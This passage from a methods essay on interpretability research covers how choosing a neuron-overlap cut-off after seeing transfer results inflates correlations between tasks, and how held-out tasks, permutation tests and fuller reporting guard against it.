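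The best measure depends on the purpose. The dot product of activations has an advantage for predicting the side effects of a training step, because it comes from the mathematics of the update. Plotting overlap across a range of cut-offs, with a shuffle test at each one, is probably enough to test whether tasks form groups.

### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results

Suppose a researcher trains a model on task A and then measures the effect on tasks B and C. A cut-off of two predicts that B will change more, while a cut-off of four predicts that C will. If the researcher chooses the cut-off after seeing the results, they can claim success either way.

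Choosing the threshold that gives the best result also inflates correlations. Six tasks form 15 pairs. If overlap has no relation to transfer, Spearman's correlation over 15 independent pairs varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{14}$, or 0.27. If a researcher tries ten thresholds and the results are independent, the highest correlation will be about 0.41 on average, and the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 40%.

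Neighbouring cut-offs select similar sets, so their results are not independent. If the ten correlations are correlated with each other at 0.5, the best one still averages about 0.29, which is large enough to matter when a study has few tasks. The skill-neuron study, for example, had only seven tasks, and results at other cut-offs would show how much its improved correlation depends on keeping the top 20% of neurons.

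The best protection is to choose the cut-off using one group of tasks and test it on another. The researcher should hold out whole tasks rather than pairs, because two pairs that share a task are not independent. This requires many tasks, since holding out three of six leaves only three pairs for the test. Li split text in a similar way, using 256 sequences to set the sparsity of the translation between seeds and another 1,024 to measure its accuracy.

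If there are too few tasks to hold any out, a researcher can include the choice of cut-off in the significance test by shuffling the task labels in the transfer results, finding the cut-off that gives the highest correlation, and repeating this thousands of times. The highest correlation in the real data should exceed nearly all of those from the shuffled data. This corrects the p-value, but the reported correlation is still too high.

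### What a study should report

A study that uses overlap to compare tasks should report:

- the kind of unit, the scoring method, and whether the scores kept their signs;
- every cut-off, including the SAE's sparsity, and the order in which the researchers applied them;
- the number of units in each task's set, and the total from which the researchers selected them;
- overlap at several cut-offs, with the values for random sets and unrelated tasks at each one;
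- how well the ranking of task pairs agrees between cut-offs and between two scoring methods, and, for SAE features, between seeds;
- how the researchers chose the main cut-off, how many others they tried, and whether they had already seen the transfer or fine-tuning results.
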